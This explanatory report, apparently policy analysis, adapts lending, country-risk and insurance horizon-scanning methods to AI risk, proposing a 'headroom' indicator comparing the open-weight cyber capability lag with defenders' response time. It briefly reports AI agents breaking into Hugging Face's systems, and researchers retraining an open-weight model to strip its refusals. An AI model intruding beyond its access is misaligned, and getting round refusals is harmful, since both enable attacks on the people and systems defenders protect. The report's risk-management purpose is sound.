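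Two models with the same score may also refuse different requests, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. AISI had little need to do this with V4-Pro, which refused only occasionally and usually complied when testers repeated the request. A criminal may therefore find an open-weight model more useful than a slightly better closed one that refuses to help.

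Hardware requirements can lengthen the lag, though less than one might expect. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so a lone user with one computer may wait longer than the headline lag. An organised group can rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one full attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. A developer can monitor people who buy access from it, but they can instead use other companies that host the same weights.

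### What drives catch-up

One driver is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch because the stronger model supplies worked answers to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models in violation of the terms of use. Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations, which rest on the companies' own customer records. Both companies also benefit commercially if governments act on the accusations.

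Distillation can transfer only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's outputs. This could explain a result from mid-2026, when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder, which suggested distillation as a possible reason. If closed models refuse to write attacks, their outputs contain few examples for a rival to learn from.

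GLM-5.3 complicates that explanation because it improved greatly at those tasks within two months. Z.ai says it kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and expanded the later stage of training with more tasks, simulated environments and computing power, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws, Z.ai reports that the model's score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Its account does not rule out that some training material came from other companies' models.

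Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds that Z.ai's flagship models handle only text, which lets the company concentrate its effort, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve customers with many needs. A Chinese industry that sells data for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is also growing quickly.

The mix of causes determines what a closed developer can do about the lag. If rivals depend on distillation, finding and closing the accounts they use would slow them. If most of their progress comes from their own training, the developer can do little except prepare for them to catch up.

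### From a lag to an indicator

To judge whether a lag is worrying, a developer has to compare it with the time defenders need to protect themselves. A four-month lag is plenty if they need one month but far too short if they need a year. The card lender set its red threshold early because it also needed time to respond.

The indicator proposed here is *headroom*, the time left over once defenders have prepared:

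headroom = open-weight lag − response time

A developer should calculate headroom separately for each dangerous capability, since the lag and the time needed to respond both differ. Cyber is the easiest to start with because several groups already measure the lag. For biological weapons, the response might include screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling medicines, which could take years.

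AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber. The developer should plan for 4 months, because it is worse for defenders to be caught unprepared than to prepare too early and spend some effort they could have used elsewhere.

If finding the flaws a new model could exploit takes one month, writing and testing fixes takes two, and getting most important organisations to install them takes three, the response time is 6 months. These numbers are invented, but the last stage is probably the slowest in practice. Hacktron notes that some systems stay unfixed for months or years because of old software, limited staff or the cost of downtime. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

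Subtracting the six months defenders need from the four-month lag gives a headroom of −2 months. If a closed model with the capability comes out on 1 June, the developer should expect an open-weight equivalent around 1 October. Defenders who start on 1 June finish on 1 December, two months too late. To finish in time, they have to start by 1 April, two months before the closed model's release.

A developer can do this because it tests its models before releasing them. An internal test result should therefore trigger the preparation, since a public launch comes too late. Raschka gives lags of 64 to 175 days for major open-weight releases. All are shorter than six months, so the same response would have finished late each time if it had begun at the closed model's launch. His figures describe general ability, though, and the lag in cyber may be longer.

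The thresholds below are illustrative. A developer would have to set its own and test them against past releases.

| Band | Headroom | Action the threshold forces |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 months or more | The safety team updates both estimates every quarter and after each major open-weight release |
| Amber | 0 to just under 3 months | Within two weeks, the officer responsible for the safety framework agrees with defenders who will receive warnings and early access |
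| Red | Below 0 | Preparation starts as soon as internal tests find the capability, and the chief executive approves general release only after it has run for the missing months |

Because analysts measure the lag between public releases, the red action of postponing a release may shorten it. A rival that learns from the model's outputs would have to wait too, but one that trains independently would carry on, and its model would appear sooner after the closed one. Postponement is certain to help only when defenders use the extra months.

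The estimate also deserves the caution that officials apply to the credit gap. A false alarm would make busy security teams prepare long before the model arrives, and after a few false alarms they might stop responding.

### A scenario set

An average lag describes ordinary conditions, so a developer should also ask what happens if rivals catch up much faster. The three scenarios below are modeled on a bank stress test and use illustrative numbers. The last column assumes that the developer and the defenders have agreed on contacts, access and procedures in advance, which cuts the response time from 6 months to 3.

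| Scenario | What happens | Lag | Headroom | Headroom with a faster response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Open-weight developers keep their present pace | 4 months | −2 months | +1 month |
| Faster catch-up | Better training methods or large-scale distillation halve the lag | 2 months | −4 months | −1 month |
| Immediate parity | Someone steals the weights, or a developer at the frontier publishes its own | 0 | −6 months | −3 months |

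Something close to the faster scenario has already happened, as Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it matched. A developer could follow the Federal Reserve's practice of tying scenario severity to history by keeping this scenario's lag no longer than the shortest yet observed in the domain.

There is no such record for immediate parity, and its two causes, open release and theft, need different responses. An open release is public, so defenders know at once what they face, and everyone else gains the capability on the same day. A thief may use the weights secretly or sell them to a few buyers. The victim might not notice for months, and if the theft happened before launch, the attackers would have the capability before ordinary customers did. A headroom of −6 months means preparation has to start six months before release, when the developer may not know what the model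 will be able to do. Preparation can't fully cover this case, so the developer has to make theft less likely through its own security and keep the response time short.

A shorter lag could also affect the developer's own safeguards, since some frameworks let a company relax them when a competitor's model is equally dangerous. A company that used the indicator only to decide when to relax its safeguards would do so just when defenders most needed time.

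### Responses that a developer controls

A developer cannot set the lag, but it can shorten the response time and decide when preparation starts.

*Early access for security teams* has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing before anyone else could use it. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises an outside study of 13 large US firms in the programme. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access, and about 40% more when compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the participants, so some of the difference may reflect what kind of firms they were, and disclosure does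 not mean that a flaw has been repaired. When Z.ai announced 2,436 vulnerabilities that its own systems had found in open-source projects, it had publicly disclosed only 53.

Large firms were also the ones best able to protect themselves. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, head of the AI model host Hugging Face, replies that open-weight models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Both can be right, but a hospital needs staff who know how to use such a model before it can help.

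*Warning defenders* takes far fewer resources and reaches more of them. The intelligence and security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have told organisations to expect cyberattacks to be transformed within months rather than years, CyberScoop reports. A developer can be more specific, because it knows which kinds of software its unreleased model attacks successfully. Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, about a month after Z.ai had planned to release the weights. That warning could still speed up repairs, but a warning based on headroom would have come in the spring, when Anthropic first saw what Mythos Preview could do.

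The timing of a release matters most for developers that publish model weights, since they cannot withdraw them later. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own products on 14 August and held the weights back for about two weeks for more safety work. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Özcan and colleagues go further, proposing that a developer publish a model's weights only when it has credible evidence that it can control the risks.

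If no other open-weight model has the capability, a delay like this extends the lag defenders can use by the same amount. In the baseline scenario, a two-week delay would improve the headroom from −2 months to about −1.5. Z.ai would have had to hold the weights for two months, with defenders working on repairs throughout, to bring the headroom to zero.

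## Country risk ratings, and rating jurisdictions for AI regulation

AI developers also depend on governments, which can change the rules wherever a developer sells its models. Banks and exporters have long faced a harsher form of this problem. A bank that lends abroad can lose its money even when the borrower is honest and profitable, because of something the borrower's government does or fails to prevent. Lenders call this *country risk*, and they rate countries for it to limit their exposure to each one.

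### What country risk covers

Suppose a flour mill borrows $10 million from a foreign bank. It sells flour for local currency and buys dollars twice a year to repay the loan. If the country's central bank runs short of dollars and stops selling them, the mill cannot pay, however much flour it sells. Bankers call this *transfer risk*. The mill could also fail to pay because the government seizes it or war closes it.

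The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) sets terms for the government agencies that insure exporters and their banks against losses like these. It divides country risk into five parts:

- The government suspends repayments, for instance by declaring a moratorium.
- Political or economic events abroad, or foreign laws, block the transfer of money that the borrower has already paid.
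- A law lets borrowers settle a foreign debt in local currency that no longer covers it.
- The government prevents repayment in some other way.
- War, revolution, expropriation or a natural disaster intervenes.

A government may also default on its own bonds, a risk lenders call *sovereign risk*. The two risks often occur together, but a government can default while private companies keep paying, and companies can be cut off from dollars while the government pays its bondholders. Ratings from agencies such as Moody's and S&P mainly concern the government's debt. The OECD's *Country risk classification* warns against comparing its categories with these ratings.

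### The OECD's categories

Without a common rule, governments could help their exporters by insuring them too cheaply. The countries in the OECD arrangement therefore agreed on minimum premiums, which depend partly on the buyer's country. Each rated country falls into a category from 0 (negligible risk) to 7 (highest risk). The ratings exclude the rich OECD and euro area countries.

A statistical model first estimates a country's risk from its record of paying the export credit agencies and its financial and economic situation. Experts from the agencies then consider factors the model leaves out, especially politics, and may move the country to another category. They review every country at least once a year, and sooner if something fundamental changes. The agencies must start charging at least the premium for a new category within five working days of hearing about it. They may charge more,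 and the board of Credendo, the Belgian agency that runs the model, can set a higher premium when it considers the risk greater.

Experts always have the final say on the OECD's country risk categories, according to *OECD updates country risk assessment model* by EKN, Sweden's export credit agency. The experts' categories had moved further from the model's over time, so the agencies revised the model to give more weight to governance, institutions and climate. They first used the new version in January 2024. A growing gap between the model and the experts can mean that the model is out of date or that the experts are making the same mistake. Credendo checks the classifications against decades of actual defaults, which helps show which explanation is right. Outsiders cannot work this out for a single country because the experts' discussions are confidential.

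### Working a country through the International Country Risk Guide

The *International Country Risk Guide* (ICRG), a commercial service that dates from 1980, is more open about its arithmetic. The PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology* gives the scales for 22 components. Twelve political components add up to at most 100 points, five financial ones to 50, and five economic ones to 50. More points mean less risk. The composite is half the total:

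composite = 0.5 × (political + financial + economic)

A score of 80 or more means very low risk, 70 to 79.9 low, 60 to 69.9 moderate, 50 to 59.9 high, and anything below 50 very high.

Editors award the political points by answering fixed questions about matters such as corruption, the unity of the government and the threat of war. Suppose they give an invented country 61.5 out of 100, including 9 out of 12 for external conflict. The other points come straight from published scales:

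| Component | The country's figure | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt, share of GDP | 42% | 6.0 | 10 |
| Debt service, share of exports | 18% | 8.0 | 10 |
| Current account, share of exports | −12% | 11.0 | 15 |
| Reserves, in months of imports | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Change in the exchange rate | −8% | 9.0 | 10 |
| **Financial score** | | **36.5** | **50** |
| GDP per head, share of the average country's | 45% | 2.0 | 5 |
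| Economic growth | 3.2% | 8.5 | 10 |
| Inflation | 9% | 7.5 | 10 |
| Budget balance, share of GDP | −4.5% | 5.5 | 10 |
| Current account, share of GDP | −3% | 10.5 | 15 |
| **Economic score** | | **34.0** | **50** |

The composite is 0.5 × (61.5 + 36.5 + 34.0) = 66, which is moderate risk.

Now suppose the country prepares to invade a neighbour, and the editors cut its score for external conflict from 9 to 2. The composite falls by only 3.5 points, to 62.5, and the country is still rated a moderate risk, because the other 21 components outweigh the one that matters most. The PRS Group acknowledges that a good score in one area can make up for a poor one elsewhere, and it suggests that customers change the weights to suit their business. It also publishes best-case and worst-case forecasts for one and five years ahead. A bank that looks only at the composite would miss both the drop in the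 external conflict score and these forecasts.

### From a rating to a limit or a reserve

A rating protects a bank only if it changes how much the bank lends. Suppose a bank with $10 billion of capital lends at most 5% of its capital to any moderate-risk country and 2% to any high-risk one. It has lent $430 million to the invented country, within the $500 million limit. If the composite falls to 59, the country becomes high-risk and the limit drops to $200 million.

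The bank cannot demand its money back early, but $180 million of the loans fall due within six months. If it doesn't renew them, its exposure falls to $250 million, and it then has to sell or insure another $50 million. Selling and insuring will both be expensive if other banks are doing the same. Short loans give a lender more control over its exposure than long ones, although a country that relies on short loans is easier to push into a crisis.

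After several Latin American countries stopped paying their debts, Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which told US bank supervisors to require a special reserve against loans already impaired by transfer risk. A Federal Register notice (2003) describes how an interagency committee sorted countries by conditions that might make transfer risk worse. Under the rule that BankersOnline reproduces, the supervisors jointly decide at least once a year which foreign loans need the reserve, how large it must be, and whether banks may reduce it.

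If the agencies required 10% on a $40 million loan in the first year and another 15% in the second, the bank would set aside $4 million and then another $6 million. The money comes out of the bank's income and does not count as capital, so the bank cannot present a doubtful loan as sound. But the agencies act only after a country's borrowers have been unable to pay for a long time, so banks have to rely on country limits for prevention.

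### Late downgrades in Asia

Rating agencies gave lenders little warning of the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Moody's had lowered Thailand's rating only once, in April, before the country gave up its fixed exchange rate in July, and S&P waited until September. The agencies first cut South Korea's rating in the autumn, and Indonesia's and Malaysia's at the end of the year. By December Moody's had cut South Korea by six steps on its scale and Thailand by five, leaving both below investment grade.

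Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999), in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, argued that the agencies then made the Asian crisis worse. They estimated how ratings in 17 countries between 1989 and 1998 depended on growth, debt, budget deficits and similar figures, and used the result to predict each Asian country's rating. Before the crisis, South Korea's actual rating was about two steps higher than predicted, and Thailand's was one or two steps higher. Afterwards, both ratings were lower than predicted. According to the model, neither country should have fallen below investment grade.

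Falling below investment grade raises a borrower's interest rate because many institutional investors are not allowed to hold such bonds, or must hold extra capital against them. Ferri and colleagues cite 1994 figures from Moody's in which a fall of about eight steps within investment grade added roughly one percentage point to the rate. Falling two more steps, to below investment grade, added another point. Ferri and colleagues suggest that the agencies, embarrassed by missing the crisis, became too harsh in order to rebuild their reputations.

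Their evidence that the agencies were slow to downgrade is much stronger than their evidence that the eventual cuts were excessive. The estimated model explained only about a third of the variation in ratings, so it is a rough guide to the rating South Korea deserved. The agencies also had a plausible reason to change how they judged these countries. Governments in the region had sound budgets, and the trouble came from short-term foreign debts owed by private companies and banks, which the agencies' statistical models had left out.

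*The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises* rejects the claim that ratings greatly accelerated the crisis, because most downgrades came shortly before it ended and some came after recovery had begun. Kaminsky and Schmukler mention a 2001 study that supported the view that ratings follow booms and slumps but questioned whether the downgrades raised borrowing costs. Critics and defenders of the agencies can agree that lenders who waited for a downgrade learned of the crisis from other sources first.

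### Russia in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, all three big agencies rated it investment grade. The rating was based on Russia's finances. Its government debt was only about 20% of GDP and it held nearly $650 billion in reserves, as BusinessLIVE's *S&P cuts Russia's rating to junk, Moody's issues junk warning* (2022) noted at the time. The Moscow Times' *Fitch, Moody's Slash Russia's Sovereign Debt to Junk* (2022) reports two of the downgrades that followed, and Euronews (2022) tracked the price of insurance against a Russian default. *New country risk classifications for Russia and Belarus* (2022), in the AGA-Report from Germany's export credit scheme, covers the OECD's decision to reclassify both countries.

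| Measure | Before the invasion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB− | CCC− on 3 March |
| Moody's | Baa3 | B3 within about a week |
| Fitch | BBB | B within about a week |
| Cost of insuring Russian debt for five years | Just over 2% a year in mid-February | Nearly 20% a year in early March |
| OECD category | 4 | 7 from 18 March |

Dividing the insurance price by the share of the debt that investors expect to lose in a default gives a rough probability of default. If that share is 60%, a price of 2% implies a chance of about 3% a year, and a price of 20% implies about 33%. Investors reacted faster than the rating agencies, but in mid-February they did not expect a default either.

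The agencies had measured Russia's reserves correctly but had not allowed for the possibility that Russia would lose access to them. S&P Global Ratings' *Russia Ratings Lowered To 'CCC-' And Kept On CreditWatch Negative* (2022) estimated that sanctions had put up to half of the reserves out of reach, undermining what had been the country's outstanding strength as a borrower. Russia had also restricted payments to foreigners. ICRG's scoring could not have revealed this weakness, because reserves account for at most 5 of its 200 points. A country that lost all its reserves overnight would lose at most 2.5 points from its 100-point composite score, although its other scores might then fall too.

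### The case for slow ratings

Ratings change slowly by design. Cantor and Mann (2006), in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, wrote for Moody's that investors, borrowers and regulators want ratings to be stable as well as accurate. A downgrade can force a fund to sell bonds, and reversing it a month later does not undo the sale. Customers also want an opinion that differs from the market price, which they can already see. Moody's could have made its ratings better at predicting defaults in the short term, but it would have had to change them more often.

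Moody's was defending its own product, but a later study gives the defence some support. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (Kiff and Kisser, 2018) examined banks' internal ratings, which also try to ignore temporary swings, and found no evidence that stability made them less accurate. The study covered bank loans, however, not governments. Few governments default, and a rating that ignores small changes for years may have to fall nine steps in a week, as S&P's rating of Russia did.

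A slow rating suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how much to lend to a country over ten years, but it needs a faster process alongside it for emergencies. The OECD's experts held an extraordinary review after the invasion instead of waiting for their next scheduled meeting. EU rules require S&P to publish its ratings of governments on a fixed calendar but let it depart from the calendar if it explains why, as it did on 3 March.

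### Scoring AI rules by jurisdiction

An AI developer can rate jurisdictions in much the same way, with a default estimate that experts adjust. For each law or proposal, the developer records its stage, the date on which its duties apply, the probability that they will apply within a chosen period, and the effect on the company. The stage determines the default probability. Illustrative defaults are 10% for an introduced bill, 40% once one chamber has passed it, 80% once both have, 95% for a law whose duties have not yet begun, and 100% for one in force. A lawyer may change the default but has to write down the reason.

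Effect runs from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the law could stop the company from selling its main product. The score is:

score = probability × effect

The scores below are for an invented US developer that sells general-purpose models at home and in the EU, but not in China. They reflect conditions in October 2026 and cover the following 18 months.

| Entry | Stage | Duties apply from | Probability | Effect | Score |
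|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2026 | 100% | 8 | 8.0 |
| California: SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | 100% | 5 | 5.0 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Enacted | 1 January 2027 | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| EU: duties for high-risk uses | Enacted, then delayed | 2 December 2027 | 80% | 4 | 3.2 |
| US: binding federal duties for frontier developers | Proposals | No date | 20% | 7 | 1.4 |
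| China: rules on humanlike AI services | In force | 15 July 2026 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies became exposed to these fines without any change to the law's text that day, so the tracker needs separate dates for duties and penalties.

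New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as California's SB 53 already does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) confirms the January date. The score is slightly below the default because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a judge or Congress could override several at once. The probabilities for California and New York therefore tend to fall together, as the ratings of neighbouring countries did in 1997.

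The federal entry starts at 10%. The lawyer raises it because OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press describes it as voluntary, so it does not raise the score. The tracker should also watch how agencies use existing laws. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers, which required no new statute.

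China's rules score zero because this developer has no customers there. A Chinese developer would give the same rules a high score, and some Chinese developers had to respond before the rules took effect. In July the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents. Exposure depends on where a company sells, which the company can change.

State bills need checking most often because they can jump several stages in a few weeks. In Illinois, once both chambers have passed a bill, the governor has 60 days after receiving it to act, and it becomes law if he does nothing. Bills lapse if they have not passed both chambers when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. With an effect of 5, the Illinois bill SB 315 would score 0.5 in committee, 4.0 after passing both chambers and 4.75 once signed, even if its wording stayed the same.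 The tracker should take the stage from the legislature's record on the day of scoring, because news reports soon go out of date.

Averaging the scores into one figure for the world, as ICRG does with a country's components, would be a mistake because a developer must obey every law that applies to it, and mild rules in one place do not make up for strict ones in another. The tracker covers only rules that somebody has already drafted. For risks that no legislature has taken up, insurers turn to surveys of experts.

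### Why counting the days fails

Many compliance teams would start with a simpler indicator, the number of days until a duty applies. That count can mislead if lawmakers change the date, as happened with the EU's high-risk duties, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and access to credit. The original law applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, when 256 days remained. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

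A counter with a red threshold of 90 days would have turned red on 4 May, fallen to 7 on 26 July, and jumped to 493 the next day. For twelve weeks it would have signalled growing urgency while the chance that the duties would apply on time was shrinking. Its count of the days would have been correct, but it made no allowance for a possible delay.

A company that ignored the deadline and waited for the delay would have been taking a gamble, though. Suppose it needs 200 days to comply, so it has to start by 14 January. On that day it puts the chance of a delay at 70%. If it starts and the delay comes, it wastes €1 million on work that it must redo later. If it waits and the delay fails, it loses €8 million because it has to withdraw its product. The expected costs are:

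- starting now: 0.7 × €1 million = €0.7 million
- waiting: 0.3 × €8 million = €2.4 million

The company should start preparing even though it expects a delay. Waiting becomes cheaper only when the chance that the original date holds falls below one in nine. That probability is a better trigger than a number of days because it accounts for the date, the time needed to prepare and the cost of being wrong. With the new date, the company has until 16 May 2027 to start, and it should keep checking whether the date will move again.

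### Legal exposure and danger

When the EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, a company selling software that ranks job applicants faced less legal risk in 2026, but the software was just as likely to reject good applicants unfairly. If the company combined legal risk and the risk to applicants in one rating, the delay would make its product look safer.

ICRG's bands illustrate the error. Suppose a company scores itself out of 100, where more points mean less risk. Before the delay, it scores 40 for legal exposure and 45 for the danger its product poses to other people. The average is 42.5, which ICRG would call very high risk. The delay raises the legal score to 60 and the average to 52.5, which ICRG would call high risk. A manager who looks only at the average might relax a safeguard even though the product is no safer.

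The developer should therefore track legal exposure and danger separately and use them for different decisions. Legal exposure should determine when to start compliance work, how much to spend on it and where to sell. Model tests, incidents and the margin defenders still have should determine the safeguards. A fall in legal exposure should never be enough reason to loosen a safeguard that the developer adopted because of the danger.

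The law can still affect the danger indirectly. If a government repeals a rule, a careless competitor may drop safeguards it kept only to comply. This would raise the danger to everyone even though each company's legal exposure falls. Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its own requirements when competitors are careless, so one repeal could loosen safeguards at several companies in turn. A developer that sees a repeal coming should check which safeguards its competitors keep only because the law requires them, and raise its estimate of the danger if they are likely to drop them.

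## Emerging-risk surveys and horizon scanning at insurers

Insurers use *horizon scanning*, an organised search for early signs of risks that are new or not yet measurable. They need it because a policy they sell today may oblige them to pay decades later for a hazard that nobody considered when setting the price. Such hazards have left no evidence like the past defaults a lender uses to estimate card defaults, or the drafted bill a lawyer can score.

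### Asbestos

For much of the twentieth century, US companies bought liability policies that covered any injury occurring during the policy year, no matter when the injured person made a claim. Asbestos diseases can take 20 to 50 years to appear, so an insurer could owe money in 1995 on a policy from 1965. Suppose it had insured a factory with 200 workers in 1965, at a premium based on the risk of falls and burns. If one worker in 20 later became ill and each claim cost $500,000, the insurer would owe $5 million for a hazard it had not included in the premium.

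Swiss Re (2019) put the industry's asbestos losses at $100 billion and growing. As a reinsurer, the company insures other insurers, so a hazard hidden in many firms' policies can accumulate on its books. In 2000 its chief risk officer asked what the next asbestos would be, and the company built its scanning system to avoid similar surprises.

Scanning early helps because an insurer can change next year's policies but not the ones it has already sold. But Swiss Re's *Emerging risks* explains that pricing or excluding a risk too soon may leave clients without adequate cover, while waiting may expose the insurer to larger losses.

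### How SONAR sorts signals

Swiss Re calls its system SONAR, for "systematic observation of notions associated with risk". Underwriters, client managers, risk experts and other staff post signals on an internal platform, and their colleagues comment on them. Specialists group related signals, add others from outside researchers and scanning software, and investigate a few in depth. Most of the filtering happens after submission. Swiss Re's *Our SONAR framework* says that many signals never become risks, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

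The specialists sort the surviving themes by likely impact, by time frame and by the line of business with the most exposure, according to Swiss Re's *SONAR* page. The company publishes a selection, and the 2025 edition was still the newest on its website in June 2026. Swiss Re's *SONAR* (2025) rates eight emerging risks:

| Impact | Short term | Medium term |
|---|---|---|
| High | Extreme heat; deepfakes and disinformation that help people defraud insurers | None |
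| Medium | Fungi that adapt to warmer conditions; new technology in healthcare | Lawsuits over plastics; shortages of skilled workers |
| Low | New uses of drones | Ultra-processed foods |

Each entry describes how a hazard could lead to an insurance claim. The drone entry notes that DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, switched off the software barriers that kept its drones away from airports. A single aircraft accident can lead to claims of hundreds of millions of dollars. The entry scores the possible impact on six areas of an insurer's business from 0 to 4, but includes no probability or recommended changes for underwriters.

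Inside the company, a signal can pass through four stages, which Bassi (2010) listed in a presentation on SONAR: identification produces a watchlist, assessment a report on the risk, implementation a set of recommendations, and monitoring progress reports and audits. Antibiotic resistance passed through all four. An employee flagged it in 2010, and it stayed on the group's map of emerging risks from 2012 to 2017. The life and health researchers added it to their influenza model, with resistance at 20–40% and at 100%, and their division took responsibility for reporting on it. By April 2018, eight years after the first signal, it had reached the group's risk update. That pace may suit a hazard that builds up over decades, but an AI developer has only months to respond.

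### What a poll of concern measures

Other organisations survey large numbers of people about risks. The insurer Allianz does this every year for its Risk Barometer. Allianz Commercial reports that 3,338 risk management experts from 97 countries and territories took part in the 2026 edition, and each could name up to three risks. Cyber incidents ranked first in every region. AI rose from tenth place to second, with 32% of respondents naming it, the largest jump of the year according to Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026).

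For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts rated the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, so the same hazard can look minor or major depending on the time horizon.

| | SONAR | Allianz Risk Barometer | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Swiss Re staff and outside experts | Risk managers, brokers, insurers and other business experts | Experts from business, government, academia and civil society |
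| What they judge | Impact and timing of new or changing risks | Up to three main concerns for the year ahead | Severity of 33 listed risks |
| Result | A rating with a description of how losses could arise | The share of people naming each risk | A ranking for each period |

The 32% for AI is the share of respondents who chose it, so it doesn't measure the probability or size of a loss. Each respondent can choose only three risks, so if many more choose AI, the share for at least one other risk has to fall, even if that risk is as dangerous as before.

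This may help explain why natural catastrophes dropped from third place to fifth in 2026. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026) reports that insured losses from them were heading for $107 billion in 2025, the sixth year in a row above $100 billion. Respondents had some reason to worry less, since losses were below the ten-year average. But a developer who read the ranking as a measure of danger would conclude that storms and floods had become a smaller problem in general.

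Insurers can use a poll to estimate demand for a new kind of cover, and a company can use one to check whether its own list of risks omits something that thousands of its peers worry about. The Forum's survey is weaker at finding unknown risks because respondents rate an existing list.

### How a warning reaches the board

An insurer can read all three publications and change nothing, but the EU's Solvency II rules make that harder by requiring an *own risk and solvency assessment* (ORSA). Larger US insurers have a similar duty. The insurer examines all the risks it faces, including those that the standard capital formula leaves out, and works out how much capital it needs to stay within the risk limits its board has approved. It does this at least once a year, and without delay if its risk profile changes significantly. The board takes part, and the supervisor receives the results.

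An invented example shows how a signal can become a decision. An insurer has €1,200 million of capital against a legal requirement of €800 million, a ratio of 150%, and its board wants the ratio to stay above 130%. An underwriter points out that the company's property policies do not mention computer attacks, so a court might make the company pay for the damage from one. Those policies insure €6 billion of property. The risk team considers an attack that spreads between customers and causes losses of 3% of the insured value, or €180 million. That would leave €1,020 million of capital and a ratio of 127.5%, below the board's limit.

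The board must now exclude such attacks from new policies, buy reinsurance for at least €20 million of the loss, or raise €20 million of capital. That conclusion depends on the 3%, which is a guess. At 2%, the loss would be €120 million, the ratio would be 135%, and the board wouldn't have to act. The assessment can't remove that uncertainty, but it records the guess so that the directors and the supervisor can challenge it.

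Supervisors also choose topics themselves. From January 2027, EU insurers with a material exposure to climate change will have to use long-term climate scenarios. The *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), lists the effect of AI and other technology on insurers' cyber resilience as one of three themes for sector-wide monitoring this year.

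### Silent cyber cover at Lloyd's

The invented insurer's problem was real, and the industry called it *silent cyber*. Swiss Re's first public *SONAR* report (2013) described part of it, warning that cyberattacks could trigger cover for interrupted business and cause large losses. It rated cyberattacks as medium impact, within one to three years.

The UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, raised the issue with firms in November 2016 after finding that their silent exposure was material and that few had a clear strategy for it. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered every risk they did not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the last insurers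 settled in January 2024.

In July 2019, Lloyd's of London, a market where many separate syndicates sell insurance under common rules, told syndicates they could no longer leave it unclear whether their policies covered losses from cyber events. From 1 January 2020, every policy covering damage to a customer's own property had to explicitly include or exclude those losses. The requirement was extended to other kinds of policy in stages until July 2021.

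The SONAR entry appeared more than six years before the first deadline, and the costly attack happened in between. There is no evidence that the entry led to the rule, and the supervisor had carried out its own review. The report described the danger early, but policies changed across the market only when an authority could ask every underwriter the same yes-or-no question, with a deadline.

A property insurer that excludes cyber losses reduces its own risk, but its customers are as likely to be attacked as before and must now buy separate cover or bear the loss. Likewise, an AI developer that only forbids a dangerous use in its terms of service reduces its own legal exposure without reducing the danger.

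Insurers have started to apply the lesson of silent cyber to AI. Swiss Re's list of past high-impact themes includes one from 2024 on unintended insurance losses from AI and what insurers can learn about them from silent cyber.

### The record on pandemics

The hardest test of these surveys came in early 2020. All the judgements below date from before the outbreak was widely known.

| Publication | Where pandemics stood |
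|---|---|
| SONAR, 2013 | "Emerging infectious diseases": medium impact, within one to three years |
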